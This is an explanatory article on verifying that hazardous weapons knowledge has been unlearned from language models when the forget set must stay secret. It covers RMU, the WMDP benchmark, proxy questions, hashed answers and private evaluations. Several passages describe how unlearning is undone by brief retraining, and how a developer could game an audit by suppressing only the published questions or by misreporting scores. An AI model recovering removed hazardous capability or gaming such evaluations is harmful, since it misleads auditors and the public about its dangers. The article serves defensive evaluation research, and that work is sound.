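# Auditing the Unlearning of Hazardous Knowledge Without Disclosing the Forget Set

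## Unlearning, the forget set and the reasons it stays secret

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer has certain knowledge, or no longer reflects certain training data. The idea grew out of privacy law, which lets people ask a company to delete their personal data. The company may already have trained a model on that data. AI safety researchers have since proposed using unlearning to remove from large language models (the systems behind chatbots) knowledge that would help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or attack a computer network.

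When a developer claims to have removed hazardous knowledge from a model, others will want the claim checked. An auditor would normally start from the forget set, the data that defines what the model had to unlearn. For weapons knowledge, that data may amount to a manual, so its holders have good reason to keep it from the auditor and even better reason to keep it from everyone else. The auditor then has to check the removal without seeing the data.

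### What there is to remove

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training gradually adjusts until the model predicts text well. These numbers don't contain a sentence about anthrax that someone could delete. In practice, saying that a model knows something means that it answers correctly when asked in a suitable way, and it matters a great deal which ways of asking count as suitable.

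*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that an administrator can find and delete a row in a database, but nobody can cleanly locate one training example in a model's weights. A developer can instead leave the example out and train a new model. This works for a particular scientific paper on designing novel viruses, but not for "how to synthesize a toxic molecule", because a model can pick up that ability from patterns across many texts, even if none of them contains the recipe. The paper also notes that an image model trained without a single copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still produce something that looks like Spiderman.

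Unlearning methods usually use two datasets. The forget set defines what the model is to unlearn. The retain set helps preserve the model's other abilities, since a change strong enough to damage one ability tends to damage related ones. In the privacy literature, the retain set is the rest of the training data, but in work on hazardous knowledge it can be any harmless text that helps preserve those abilities.

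### Exact removal, approximate removal and the removal of a field

The strictest aim is to make the model what it would have been without the forget set. Call the training data *D*, the forget set *F* and the remainder *R*. Training involves chance (the order of the data, the starting weights), so the same data can yield many slightly different models, each with some probability. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the standard definition: unlearning is exact if the probability distribution over models after unlearning is identical to the distribution that training on *R* alone would produce. In symbols, with Θ′ for the unlearned model and Θ_R for the retrained one:

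$$P(\Theta') = P(\Theta_R)$$

Retraining from scratch meets this by construction, but is often too expensive for today's largest models. *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of verification methods by Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), describes one cheaper scheme, called SISA, which splits the training data into shards, trains a separate small model on each and combines the results. Deleting data then requires retraining only the model for the affected shard. But the developer must build the model this way from the start, so SISA cannot be applied to a large language model trained as a single network.

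Approximate removal asks only that the two distributions lie close together:

$$\text{Dist}(P(\Theta'), P(\Theta_R)) \le \tau$$

Here Dist is some measure of distance, over the weights or over the model's behaviour, and τ is the tolerance. A popular version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation reveals about any one record. It requires that, for every set *S* of possible models,

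$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta$$

and that the same hold with the two models exchanged. If ε and δ are small, no examination of the model can tell with much confidence whether it came from unlearning or from honest retraining. Methods with proofs of this kind exist, although Bogen and colleagues note that researchers developed nearly all of them for classifiers and similar systems, and that they do not carry over directly to models that generate text.

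Someone worried about bioweapons wants to remove a whole field of knowledge from a model, which neither definition covers. There is no list of records whose influence could be deleted, and somebody has to decide where the field ends. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that is to "forget" bomb-making should lose only step-by-step instructions or also a good deal of chemistry. They regard that as a policy question. They would keep the word "unlearning" for the removal of a defined data set, and they class work on hazardous knowledge as capability suppression. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, use the word more loosely and speak of "heuristic unlearning".

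The complaint about terminology has merit, because exact and approximate removal have a definite model to compare against, the one retrained on *R*, while the removal of a field may have none. But the stricter definition would not give a safety auditor what she needs. A model could exactly match one retrained without a given set of virology papers and still answer the dangerous questions using what it learned from other papers. The wider usage is now established, and for weapons knowledge it describes the aim that matters.

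A forget set for a field is therefore only a sample of it, and need not have been in the training data. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) tested this by comparing forget sets of machine-written textbook passages with sets that experts had put together for biosecurity and cybersecurity. The synthetic sets worked nearly as well as the expert sets, and in some settings better.

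The sample can also miss much of the field. *SHRED* (2026) reports a test that searched a widely used benchmark's forget sets for the longer words in each correct answer. At least one word appeared for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. The test is crude, since a forget set may express an answer in other words, but the results give little reason to assume that a developer who has worked through the forget set has covered the subject.

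### A method at work: CUT and RMU

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public benchmark of multiple-choice questions on knowledge adjacent to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released it in *The WMDP Benchmark* together with an unlearning method. The first version of the paper used a method called CUT, which they later replaced with a revised one, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU is worth knowing in detail because so much later work tests or attacks it.

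Each layer of a language model turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use in their own computations. RMU corrupts the activations for hazardous text at one fairly early layer, so the later layers have no meaningful input to use.

The developer picks a layer ℓ, keeps a frozen copy of the original model and draws a random direction **u**, which stays fixed from then on. (CUT used keywords for the subject to construct its direction; a random one turned out to suffice.) The forget loss measures how far the activations on hazardous text are from a large multiple of **u**:

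$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{n_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2\right]$$

For a text from the forget set, this loss is the squared distance between the activations of the model under training and the target *c***u**, averaged over the text's $n_f$ tokens. The number *c* sets how large the target is. Reducing the loss pushes the activations for every hazardous passage toward the same oversized, meaningless vector.

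The retain loss does the opposite job on harmless text. It measures how far the activations have drifted from those of the frozen copy:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{n_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Training then minimises the weighted sum

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{retain}}$$

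where α says how much the developer cares about preserving everything else. It changes weights only in layer ℓ and the two layers before it.

Unlearning depends a good deal on the settings. For CUT, Li and colleagues settled on α = 5,000 for Zephyr-7B and α = 7 for Yi-34B. The biology forget set consisted of papers from PubMed, the public index of biomedical literature. For the retain set, they first collected general biology texts, then replaced them with Wikipedia articles, because retain data too close to the forget set retaught the model what the forget loss was removing.

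RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. The detailed figures for CUT show damage to neighbouring subjects. On a standard set of exam questions, the same model's virology score fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, though its college biology score hardly changed (65.3% to 64.6%). The loss in virology will matter to a developer who wants to sell a model to medical researchers.

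Sources differ on whether RMU removes hazardous knowledge or only blocks access to it. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, a web page that introduced the project under the paper's title, states without qualification that unlearning methods remove hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether". The paper is more careful, and its account is the one to rely on. Because RMU alters only three layers, the paper says, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

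### Why nobody can simply publish the forget set

The WMDP biology forget set is restricted because the selection of papers would itself help an attacker, even though every paper in it was already in the scientific literature. WMDP's biologists began with threat models, asking which steps an attacker would have to get through, and wrote questions on those steps from particular papers, which make up the forget set. Somebody without training could spend a long time finding out which few thousand articles, among millions, bear on making a virus more dangerous, and the forget set would give them that list. Li and colleagues test only precursors and neighbours of dangerous knowledge in their public questions for much the same reason, since a data set of the sensitive material itself would make attackers more capable.

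Better forget sets are also likely to be more dangerous. *RepSelect* (2026) started from 189 short-answer WMDP biology questions and generated three sentences for each, stating the essential harmful fact and as little else as possible. Leaving out the surrounding text greatly reduced the damage to the model's other abilities, and the paper recommends that future designers do the same. Its corpus could be released publicly because it paraphrases questions that experts had already screened. Applying the same method to knowledge that experts would have screened out would produce a concise list of the facts an attacker lacks.

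The law may also forbid publishing the forget set. Li and colleagues designed the WMDP questions to be safe to publish, but they still removed those that domain experts flagged as sensitive and had two other experts check every biology and chemistry question. Before release, outside counsel then assessed the questions under the two main sets of American export controls, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations. If the custodian, the party that lawfully holds the hazardous data, is a government laboratory, some of the data may also be classified, in which case even a willing custodian could not show it to an auditor who lacks clearance.

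The WMDP biology corpus is neither fully public nor secret. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped to build the benchmark, distributes it through an online request form. Applicants give their name, email address and institutional affiliations, list every collaborator who may have access, and, if they are academics, name their principal investigator. They agree not to share the data with anyone not listed without explicit permission. The Center for AI Safety's *WMDP Benchmark* collection on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, lists the biology forget corpus as a separate data set of about 24,500 rows.

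These controls are light and rely largely on the applicant's word. They are probably adequate for a selection of open papers, but they would not be for unpublished protocols or an expert's notes on what goes wrong in the laboratory and how to fix it. Most published research on unlearning therefore uses much less hazardous material than a serious audit would cover.

### How privacy deletion differs

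Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and that right did much to shape early unlearning research. A woman who asks a company to remove her photographs from a face-recognition model already has the photographs, so she can give them to an auditor or run them through the model herself without learning anything new from them.

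Methods for checking unlearning assume that the auditor has the forget set. Xue and colleagues define the verification test as a function of the model and the forget set, and a behavioural test gives the model queries generated from the forget set. When the forget set is hazardous, the auditor does not have access to it and cannot run the test herself. She needs someone else to run it, a substitute for the data, or a proof about data that she never sees.

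### Who has to trust whom

Most of the concerns in the literature are about the developer. Xue and colleagues warn that a provider may present verification results selectively to give a false impression of compliance. A developer could also run the method on a milder data set than the one agreed on, or show the auditor one model and deploy another. The virology scores above suggest a motive for doing so.

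The developer also has reasons for caution. An auditor with access to the weights might leak them. A custodian might include so much in the forget set that the model loses useful knowledge of biology, and a developer who is not allowed to read the set would struggle to object. The custodian has to worry that anyone who handles the data might leak it, and a leak cannot be reversed.

The auditor depends on both the developer and the custodian, since she cannot see whether the forget set covers the hazardous knowledge or is mostly padding. If the developer and custodian are the same company, which may well be common, no independent person has looked at the data, and this is probably the worst arrangement. The public gets a verdict and perhaps a summary, and has to judge the auditor's competence and independence from outside, including by who chose her and who pays her.

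### Two claims that need separate evidence

When a developer announces that it has unlearned bioweapons knowledge, it may mean that it ran a stated method on a stated data set (the procedure claim) or that the resulting model lacks the knowledge (the outcome claim). Developers tend to conflate the two in their announcements, although either can be true while the other is false.

A developer's claim that it ran RMU on a custodian's virology corpus can be true even if its claim that the model no longer has the knowledge is false. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model answered only 29.9% of the WMDP biology questions correctly after RMU. After brief further training on five samples from the retain set, it answered 62.4% correctly, close to the original model's 64.4%. Feng and colleagues warn that tests of this sort can sometimes teach a model the knowledge they are meant to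 detect, but they read this jump as a sign of weak unlearning.

Suppose instead that the developer announced the unlearning without running it, and that its model was small and trained on hardly any virology. The model lacks the knowledge because it never learned it, so the outcome claim is true even though the procedure claim is a lie.

For privacy deletion by full retraining, the gap between procedure and outcome hardly matters, because a company that retrains without the woman's photographs has done what exact removal demands. With hazardous knowledge, the public cares about the outcome, and a cryptographic proof that the developer ran the agreed update on the agreed data would not show that the knowledge is gone. The procedure is still worth checking, partly because whether the weights came from that update on that data has a definite answer. Testing the model can't settle the outcome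 in the same way, since a model that has failed every dangerous question so far may still answer the next one.

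## Measuring removal with public stand-in questions

An auditor who isn't allowed to ask a model how to make a virus more dangerous can still ask about the published virology that such work builds on. If the model fails those questions, she infers that it would fail the dangerous ones too. A public test used this way is called a proxy benchmark. Researchers who study hazardous knowledge usually use WMDP.

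### What WMDP asks

Li and colleagues divide knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest level is general biology, such as what mitochondria do, which a model should keep. The highest includes a recipe for smallpox, which a model should not have. WMDP's biology questions come from the middle level, expert virology, which includes reverse genetics (techniques for reconstructing viruses).

Some questions cover precursors to the dangerous knowledge. Published research on making known pathogens more transmissible is a precursor to designing new viruses, so Li and colleagues expect a model that forgets this research to lose much of its knowledge of how to design them. In chemistry, questions about synthesis or procurement range from harmless to very sensitive, and the question writers chose ones close to the very sensitive questions while leaving those out. For cyberattacks, they broke a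 weapon into components (a payload, a trigger and a means of infection) and asked about each, preferring components with few defensive uses.

The biology questions cover each stage of an attack, from the first idea through designing, building and testing an agent to releasing it, but not equally. The questions on building include reverse genetics and evading the screening of DNA orders. Those on release mainly cover the history of bioweapons and bioterrorism, because Li and colleagues thought that anything further would be too sensitive. There may well be the fewest questions on the subjects that most worry biosecurity experts.

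At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the screening described earlier removed any that were flagged as sensitive. The set cost more than $200,000.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a high WMDP score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan, but that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker. An auditor checking removal relies entirely on the second inference, which is much harder to defend. Li and colleagues themselves warn that relying on WMDP alone may give people a false sense of safety.

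### Scores on two versions of the test

Published WMDP scores come from two versions with different questions, so a score means little unless the version is given. The first version, paired with the unlearning method CUT, had 4,157 questions. The second appears in the conference paper by Li and colleagues, where it is paired with RMU, and has 3,668. *ICCU* (2026), a later unlearning paper, breaks the smaller set down into 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

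The table gives accuracy in per cent, and random guessing would score about 25%. MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, is included to show what else the model lost.

| Version and method | Model | WMDP biology, before | After | MMLU, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, CUT | Zephyr-7B | 65.5 | 29.3 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| First version, CUT | Yi-34B | 76.3 | 30.9 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
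| Published version, RMU | Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 31.2 | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| Published version, RMU | Yi-34B | 75.3 | 30.7 | 72.6 | 70.6 |
| Published version, RMU | Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 | 34.0 | 68.2 | 67.1 |

Zephyr-7B's starting score differs by nearly two points between the versions, even though the model was unchanged. Anyone who compares the "before" score from one version with the "after" score from the other will miscalculate the drop.

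The small average losses across MMLU's 57 subjects hide large losses in a few, such as Zephyr's fall to below chance in introductory virology, mentioned earlier. Yi-34B fell from 56.6% to 27.7% in virology and from 84.0% to 46.0% in computer security, both with CUT on the first version. Chemistry is a useful control because Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn it. Zephyr's chemistry score fell only from 44.2% to 40.5%, so CUT had not simply broken the model's ability to answer WMDP questions.

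These results are from 2024, on models that were small even then. GPT-4 scored 81.6% on the first version's biology questions, which left little room to distinguish between stronger models.

### The 122 withheld questions

Li and colleagues made one direct attempt to link the public questions to the material they stand in for. While writing the benchmark, they set aside 122 biology questions that contained sensitive information as a private test. They measured Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the private and public biology questions before and after RMU, and the two scores were close both times. They concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

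With 122 questions, the margin of error is wide. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the usual 95% interval extends on either side by

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For *p* = 0.30 and *n* = 122, the margin is about 8 percentage points, so a private score of 30% is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 22% to 38%. The low end is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If the model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so at the high end it would still know about 17% of the answers, or about 21 of the 122. An auditor would need about 900 questions to narrow the margin to 3 points.

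Even that calculation understates the uncertainty, because it treats the questions as independent random draws from everything the custodian would like to ask. A model's answers to questions written from the same paper tend to be right or wrong together, which widens the real margin of error. The 122 questions are also not a random sample. Their writers were trying to produce publishable questions, and these are the ones that turned out to be unfit for publication. They are probably only slightly too hazardous to publish, and far less hazardous than an unpublished laboratory protocol.

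The agreement may also be partly due to RMU's imprecision. Like CUT, it greatly lowered scores in introductory virology, and a method that does that will probably lower scores on almost any virology questions, sensitive or not. Developers would prefer a method that preserves knowledge of ordinary virology, but the more precise the method, the less a drop on the public questions implies about the private ones. Someone would therefore have to repeat the check for each new method.

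Outsiders can't repeat the check because Li and colleagues withheld the questions. They had good reason to, but the same team wrote the benchmark, developed the method and ran the check, and readers have only their chart and description to go on. The result supports using WMDP as a first screen, but it is weak evidence that a different model, treated with a different method, lacks knowledge that a government would classify.

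Larger restricted tests would help, especially if they measure more than recall. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Ignorance* that WMDP measures factual knowledge, whereas real biological risk may also depend on interpreting images and using software tools. They cite harder tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test (Götting and colleagues, 2025), a restricted set of questions that combine text with images. The arithmetic above still applies to these tests, so a restricted test with a few hundred questions leaves a margin of several points.

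### Right answers without the knowledge

A multiple-choice question contains clues to its answer. The correct option is often longer and more exact than the others because the question's writer takes the most care over it, and a model with a decent grasp of biology can rule out options that make no sense.

O'Brien and colleagues measured how much this helps on WMDP. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. When they showed three language models the four options without the question, the models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%, about twice the rate for guessing. The highest score came from Llama 3.3, whose reported training cutoff is December 2023, three months before WMDP's release, so leaked answers can't easily explain it.

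All three models picked the correct option for 405 of the 1,273 questions. In one of these, about an enzyme in influenza, the correct option is the longest and by far the most detailed. O'Brien and colleagues removed these 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a more robust test.

They also trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on ordinary data and others on data from which they had filtered texts on dangerous biology. Such a filtered baseline gives an idea of how a model scores if it has hardly met the material. Accuracy is again in per cent:

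| Training data | All 1,273 questions | The 405 guessable ones | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |

The strongly filtered model still got 39.9% on the full set. Some relevant text may have slipped past the filter, but the filtered models fell to about chance when O'Brien and colleagues took the options out of the prompt. In this format, known as cloze, the model reads only the question *q*. The experimenter computes how probable the model finds each candidate answer *a*, token by token, and corrects for its length |*a*|:

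$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a|}\log P(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

The candidate with the highest score counts as the model's answer. The options never appear together, so the model cannot compare them. The format suits 1,076 of the questions, and the rest are of the "all of the above" kind.

These figures suggest that a model of this size that lacks the hazardous knowledge, but can still read and reason about biology, would score near 40% on the full WMDP set rather than 25%. RMU brought Zephyr-7B down to 31.2%. Zephyr is a different model, so the comparison is rough, but a score that far below the filtered models suggests that RMU also damaged the ability to work out an answer from the options.

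Question format can reverse the ranking of two removal methods. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, while filtering did slightly better on cloze questions. A developer who is allowed to choose the format therefore has some influence over which method ranks higher.

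An unlearned model can also fail a question for reasons that have little to do with what it knows. *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024) reports an experiment that replaced one randomly chosen wrong option in harmless exam questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget set. The original Zephyr-7B generally did better after the change, presumably because the odd option was easy to discard. After RMU, this single term was enough to make the model's accuracy collapse. Part of a low WMDP score may come from the same effect, and an auditor can look for it by rewording questions to avoid terms that are common in the forget set.

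### Writing an independent test

None of these checks requires access to the forget set. An auditor can hire experts to write questions from a threat model, as WMDP's writers did, and keep those questions from the developer. WMDP cost at least $48 a question. If the auditor wants 900 usable questions and the options-only check eliminates about a third, as it did for O'Brien and colleagues, she has to commission about 1,320, which would cost about $63,000 at that rate. That is little compared with the cost of training a large model. It may be harder to find enough qualified people who work for neither the developer nor the custodian.

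Li and colleagues suggest writing questions from papers that appeared after a model's training cutoff. Many of WMDP's biology questions come from open-access papers that were probably in the training data, so a model may answer them from memory. It cannot have memorised a later paper, so a correct answer to a question based on one suggests understanding. This is a demanding test of removal, because a model may lose the facts it memorised but keep enough understanding to work some of them out again.

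The auditor can also ask the developer to test its method on a harmless subject. Li and colleagues released public forget sets for economics, law and physics, taken from openly licensed textbooks. The developer can run its method on one of these, and the auditor can read all the data. When Li and colleagues used CUT to unlearn law, Zephyr's accuracy on law fell from 56.7% to 22.9%, but its accuracy on jurisprudence, which it should have kept, also fell, from 71.3% to 32.4%. Unlearning physics did less damage to related knowledge. Accuracy on physics fell from 38.8% to 22.2%, while accuracy on mathematics fell only from 34.6% to 33.5%. Such a test shows the auditor how the method behaves and how much related knowledge it removes, but it provides no evidence that the developer ran the method with the same care on the hazardous data.

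### A forget set from the name of a subject

An auditor can also make her own forget set. The method in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* needs only the name of a subject, such as biosecurity. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, lists ten subdomains of the subject. For each subdomain, it writes 20 bullet points at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD, for a total of 800. It then writes five textbook chapters for every bullet point. The 20,000 longest sentences from these 4,000 chapters form the forget set.

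With such a set and the original weights, an auditor could run the unlearning herself and use the result as a yardstick. If her model ended at 30% on WMDP and the developer's at 50%, the developer would have some explaining to do. How good the yardstick is depends on the synthetic set, and the results for biology vary a good deal. The table shows WMDP accuracy, in per cent, after unlearning with RMU and two other methods, Representation Rerouting (a form of circuit breaking) and Erasure of Language Memory:

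| Model (score before) | Method | Expert forget set | Synthetic forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (67.5) | RMU | 30.9 | 30.9 |
| Mistral-7B (67.5) | Representation Rerouting | 28.0 | 31.8 |
| Mistral-7B (67.5) | Erasure of Language Memory | 32.3 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3 8B (71.0) | RMU | 27.8 | 49.2 |
| Llama 3 8B (71.0) | Representation Rerouting | 29.2 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (71.0) | Erasure of Language Memory | 56.7 | 45.0 |

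With RMU, the synthetic set did exactly as well as the expert set on Mistral, but on Llama 3 it lowered the score only about half as much. Some of that gap may come from how the experimenters chose their settings. They kept the three that best balanced forgetting and general ability. On Llama 3, the synthetic set left general ability intact, while the expert set lowered the model's score on a test of school mathematics by about nine points. In cybersecurity, the scores for the two kinds of set were within three points of each other in five of the six combinations.

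The elaborate recipe matters. When the experimenters simply asked GPT-4o-mini for key facts about biosecurity and ran RMU on those, Llama 3 stayed at 71.2%, where it had started. *SHRED* concludes that a substantial share of WMDP's questions depend on knowledge outside the official forget set, which makes it less surprising that a set written from scratch can work at all.

A synthetic set contains only what its generator learned and will output, so it covers the textbook part of a field. The experimenters also scored everything on WMDP's public questions, so they could not tell whether unlearning from such a set would affect a model's knowledge of the unpublished material that a custodian holds. An auditor who uses the same method won't be able to tell either.

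### Questions generated from the forget set itself

Questions written without access to the forget set may miss much of what it contains, whereas someone who holds the set can use it to generate questions that cover it almost fact by fact.

Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Audit Dataset Generation for LLM Unlearning*, built a tool for this, HANKER. It first extracts facts from both the forget set and the retain set as triples, such as (Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School). It then drops every fact that the two sets share, because the model should keep those:

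$$G_{\text{test}} = G_{\text{forget}} \setminus (G_{\text{forget}} \cap G_{\text{retain}})$$

Here each *G* is a collection of triples. For each remaining fact, a language model receives the triple and its source passage and writes questions with reference answers.

Jiang and colleagues tried this on MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning news articles and books. The tool extracted 24,763 facts from the news forget set, kept 16,912 of them and produced 69,609 questions, compared with 100 in MUSE.

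The larger test found far less removal. Jiang and colleagues counted how many of a model's answers matched the reference answers in meaning. On MUSE's own questions, one unlearning method cut the count from 19 to 3, which looks like nearly complete removal. On the 69,609 questions, the count fell only 8%, from 23,605 to 21,650. Some of these questions are faulty, as a manual check rated only 76% of the extracted news facts and 61% of the book facts as accurate, but such faults alone seem unlikely to explain so large a gap. The larger test also dropped the shared facts. Including them raised one measure of memorisation from 19.7% to 26.1%, which would have led to a developer being blamed for knowledge it was right to keep.

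O'Brien and colleagues made a similar test for biology. They took 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP forget set and had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions that an expert could answer from memory but a layperson could answer only with the abstract. They ran the test with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, so the questions were answerable and the models could read the material. Models that had also undergone circuit breaking resisted answering even when given the abstract, which contained the answer. By comparing the two conditions, an auditor can tell a model that lacks a fact from one that cannot process the subject at all.

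All of this requires the forget set, and HANKER also requires the retain set. An auditor without access to these sets would have to ask the custodian to run the tool. The custodian could not give her the resulting test without disclosing the contents of the forget set, because the test would contain about four questions and answers for every fact.

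## Tests whose answers or questions stay hidden

A custodian who cannot release a full test generated from the forget set might still let others use it with either the answers or the questions hidden. Publishing only the questions lets anyone test a model without being given the answers. Hiding the questions from the developer keeps them from training the model to fail exactly those questions while leaving the rest of the knowledge intact.

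### Public questions with hashed answers

Websites have a similar problem with passwords. A site must recognise the right password, but a thief could steal a stored list of them, so the site stores a hash of each password instead. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, changing one letter gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the text. When a user types a password, the site hashes it and compares the strings.

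Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed treating the answers to dangerous questions in the same way. His protocol, hashmarking, has four steps:

1. Several experts write questions with short answers. They hash their own answers and send the auditor the questions and the hashes.
2. The auditor sends each expert the questions that the others wrote, without the hashes. The experts answer the ones they are confident about, leave the rest blank and return their answers in hashed form.
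3. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered, and any on which the hashes disagree.
4. She publishes the remaining questions with their hashes.

Anyone can then ask a model the questions, hash its answers and look for matches. The auditor never reads an answer, but she can see that the experts agree, because identical answers to a question produce identical hashes.

The experts hash each answer together with its question, which acts as what cryptographers call a salt. The same chemical name then gives a different hash for each question, so an attacker can't hash a long list of names once and look up every answer in the results, but has to hash the list again for each question.

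Bricman also recommends a deliberately slow hash function. With the settings he suggests, one core of an ordinary processor computes about one hash a minute. An honest tester needs only one hash per question, so 1,000 questions would take about 17 hours on one core.

### The cost of guessing

An attacker who doesn't know an answer can hash one candidate after another until a hash matches. With *N* candidates and *c* cores, this takes at most about *N*/*c* minutes, and about half that on average. The table gives the longest times for one question:

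| Kind of answer | Candidates | One core | 1,000 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of four options | 4 | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| A whole number from 1 to 100 | 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 1 minute |
| Which of ten statements are true | 1,024 | 17 hours | 2 minutes |
| A name from a list of 10,000 | 10,000 | 7 days | 10 minutes |
| Ten random letters | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 270 million years | 270,000 years |

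The slow function makes every guess slower by the same factor, and an attacker can offset this by renting more cores. Hashing therefore protects an answer only when the possible answers are hard to list. It would not protect the answers to WMDP, whose 3,668 questions have four options each. An attacker needs at most three guesses per question, so a single core would recover the whole answer key in under eight days.

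A written answer must match the reference answer exactly to be marked correct in a hashmark. Bricman suggests using answers such as a chemical's standard name or its SMILES string, a conventional way of writing a molecule as a line of text. But advice on rescuing a failed cell culture could be worded in a hundred ways, each with its own hash, so a hashmark would have to leave out most practical laboratory knowledge. Even a chemical name can be exposed if it is in a catalogue, because an attacker can hash every entry and look for a match. A molecule that appears in no database would be much safer.

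A language model can also narrow the search. A model that rarely gives the right answer at the first attempt may still include it among 100 attempts, which take 100 minutes to hash on one core. Bricman replies, fairly, that such a model arguably had some of the knowledge already, but someone with 100 plausible answers may have no way to choose between them until the published hash reveals which is right. An auditor could use the same search, since the number of attempts before a match gives a finer measure of what an unlearned model has kept than a pass or fail.

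One remedy is to publish no hashes. *DEP* (2026), a protocol for remote evaluation, keeps the answer key and the scoring on the benchmark owner's server, where the owner could limit the number of submissions. But even a total score reveals something about the answer key because, as Bricman points out, an attacker can change one answer, resubmit and see whether the total changes.

### What the questions give away

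A question can be informative even without its answer. Bricman cites a 2004 article in *The Atlantic* about files from an al-Qaeda hard drive. According to the article, the group became interested in biological weapons only after its enemies repeatedly said that such weapons were simple to produce. A list of questions from biosecurity experts would direct attention much more precisely than those remarks did.

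He suggests diluting the list with less sensitive questions, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If one question in ten is highly sensitive, a model could score 90% while missing all the sensitive questions, or 10% by answering only those correctly. The experts could score the sensitive questions separately, but they would then have to keep secret which questions those are.

For an unlearning audit, the larger difficulty is that the developer can read the questions too. The developer wants a low score and can use a public list of questions to decide what to suppress, whereas researchers usually worry that a model which has seen a test will score too high. The developer could also report a false score. Bricman says that hashmarks are useful only to people who genuinely want to know what their own models can do, and a developer defending a claim of removal may not be one of them.

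### Privately held tests

Keeping the whole test private is difficult because the model usually runs on the developer's servers. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, point out that an evaluator who sends questions through the developer's programming interface (API) reveals them in plain text. A contract can forbid the developer to log the questions, but the evaluator has to trust the developer to comply. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, cite a survey in which 42% of the research papers reviewed may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way, totalling about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks.

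If the weights are public, the evaluator can download the model and run the test in private. If the model is proprietary, the developer could give the evaluator the weights, or a third party could receive both the weights and the test. Either option requires trusting whoever holds them. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received readable weights of a frontier model in order to keep a test private.

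Another arrangement ran Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and the test inside a secure enclave, hardware that isolates a program from the machine's owner. The prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and covered hazards including weapons and cyberattacks. No model had processed them before. Staff at AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, encrypted the prompts, then decrypted and graded the model's outputs. The arrangement was meant to keep the prompts from Google and the model's weights and code from AVERI, whose staff saw only the prompts and the outputs. However, AVERI had to accept some proprietary Google code that it could not fully inspect.

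Private tests don't necessarily contain the most dangerous material. The restricted Virology Capabilities Test leaves out explicitly hazardous content, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). But the same report describes a Human Pathogen Capabilities Test that covers laboratory methods for pathogens biosecurity experts selected because of their potential use as weapons.

Access is also uneven. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists its lack of access to the Virology Capabilities Test as a limitation and uses other benchmarks as proxies. Most frontier developers now run their own biosecurity tests, as *BioTIER* (2026) notes, but there is little guidance on giving verified researchers controlled access. If only the developer holds a test, the company under audit can see it but outside auditors cannot.

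### A secret sample of fixed answers

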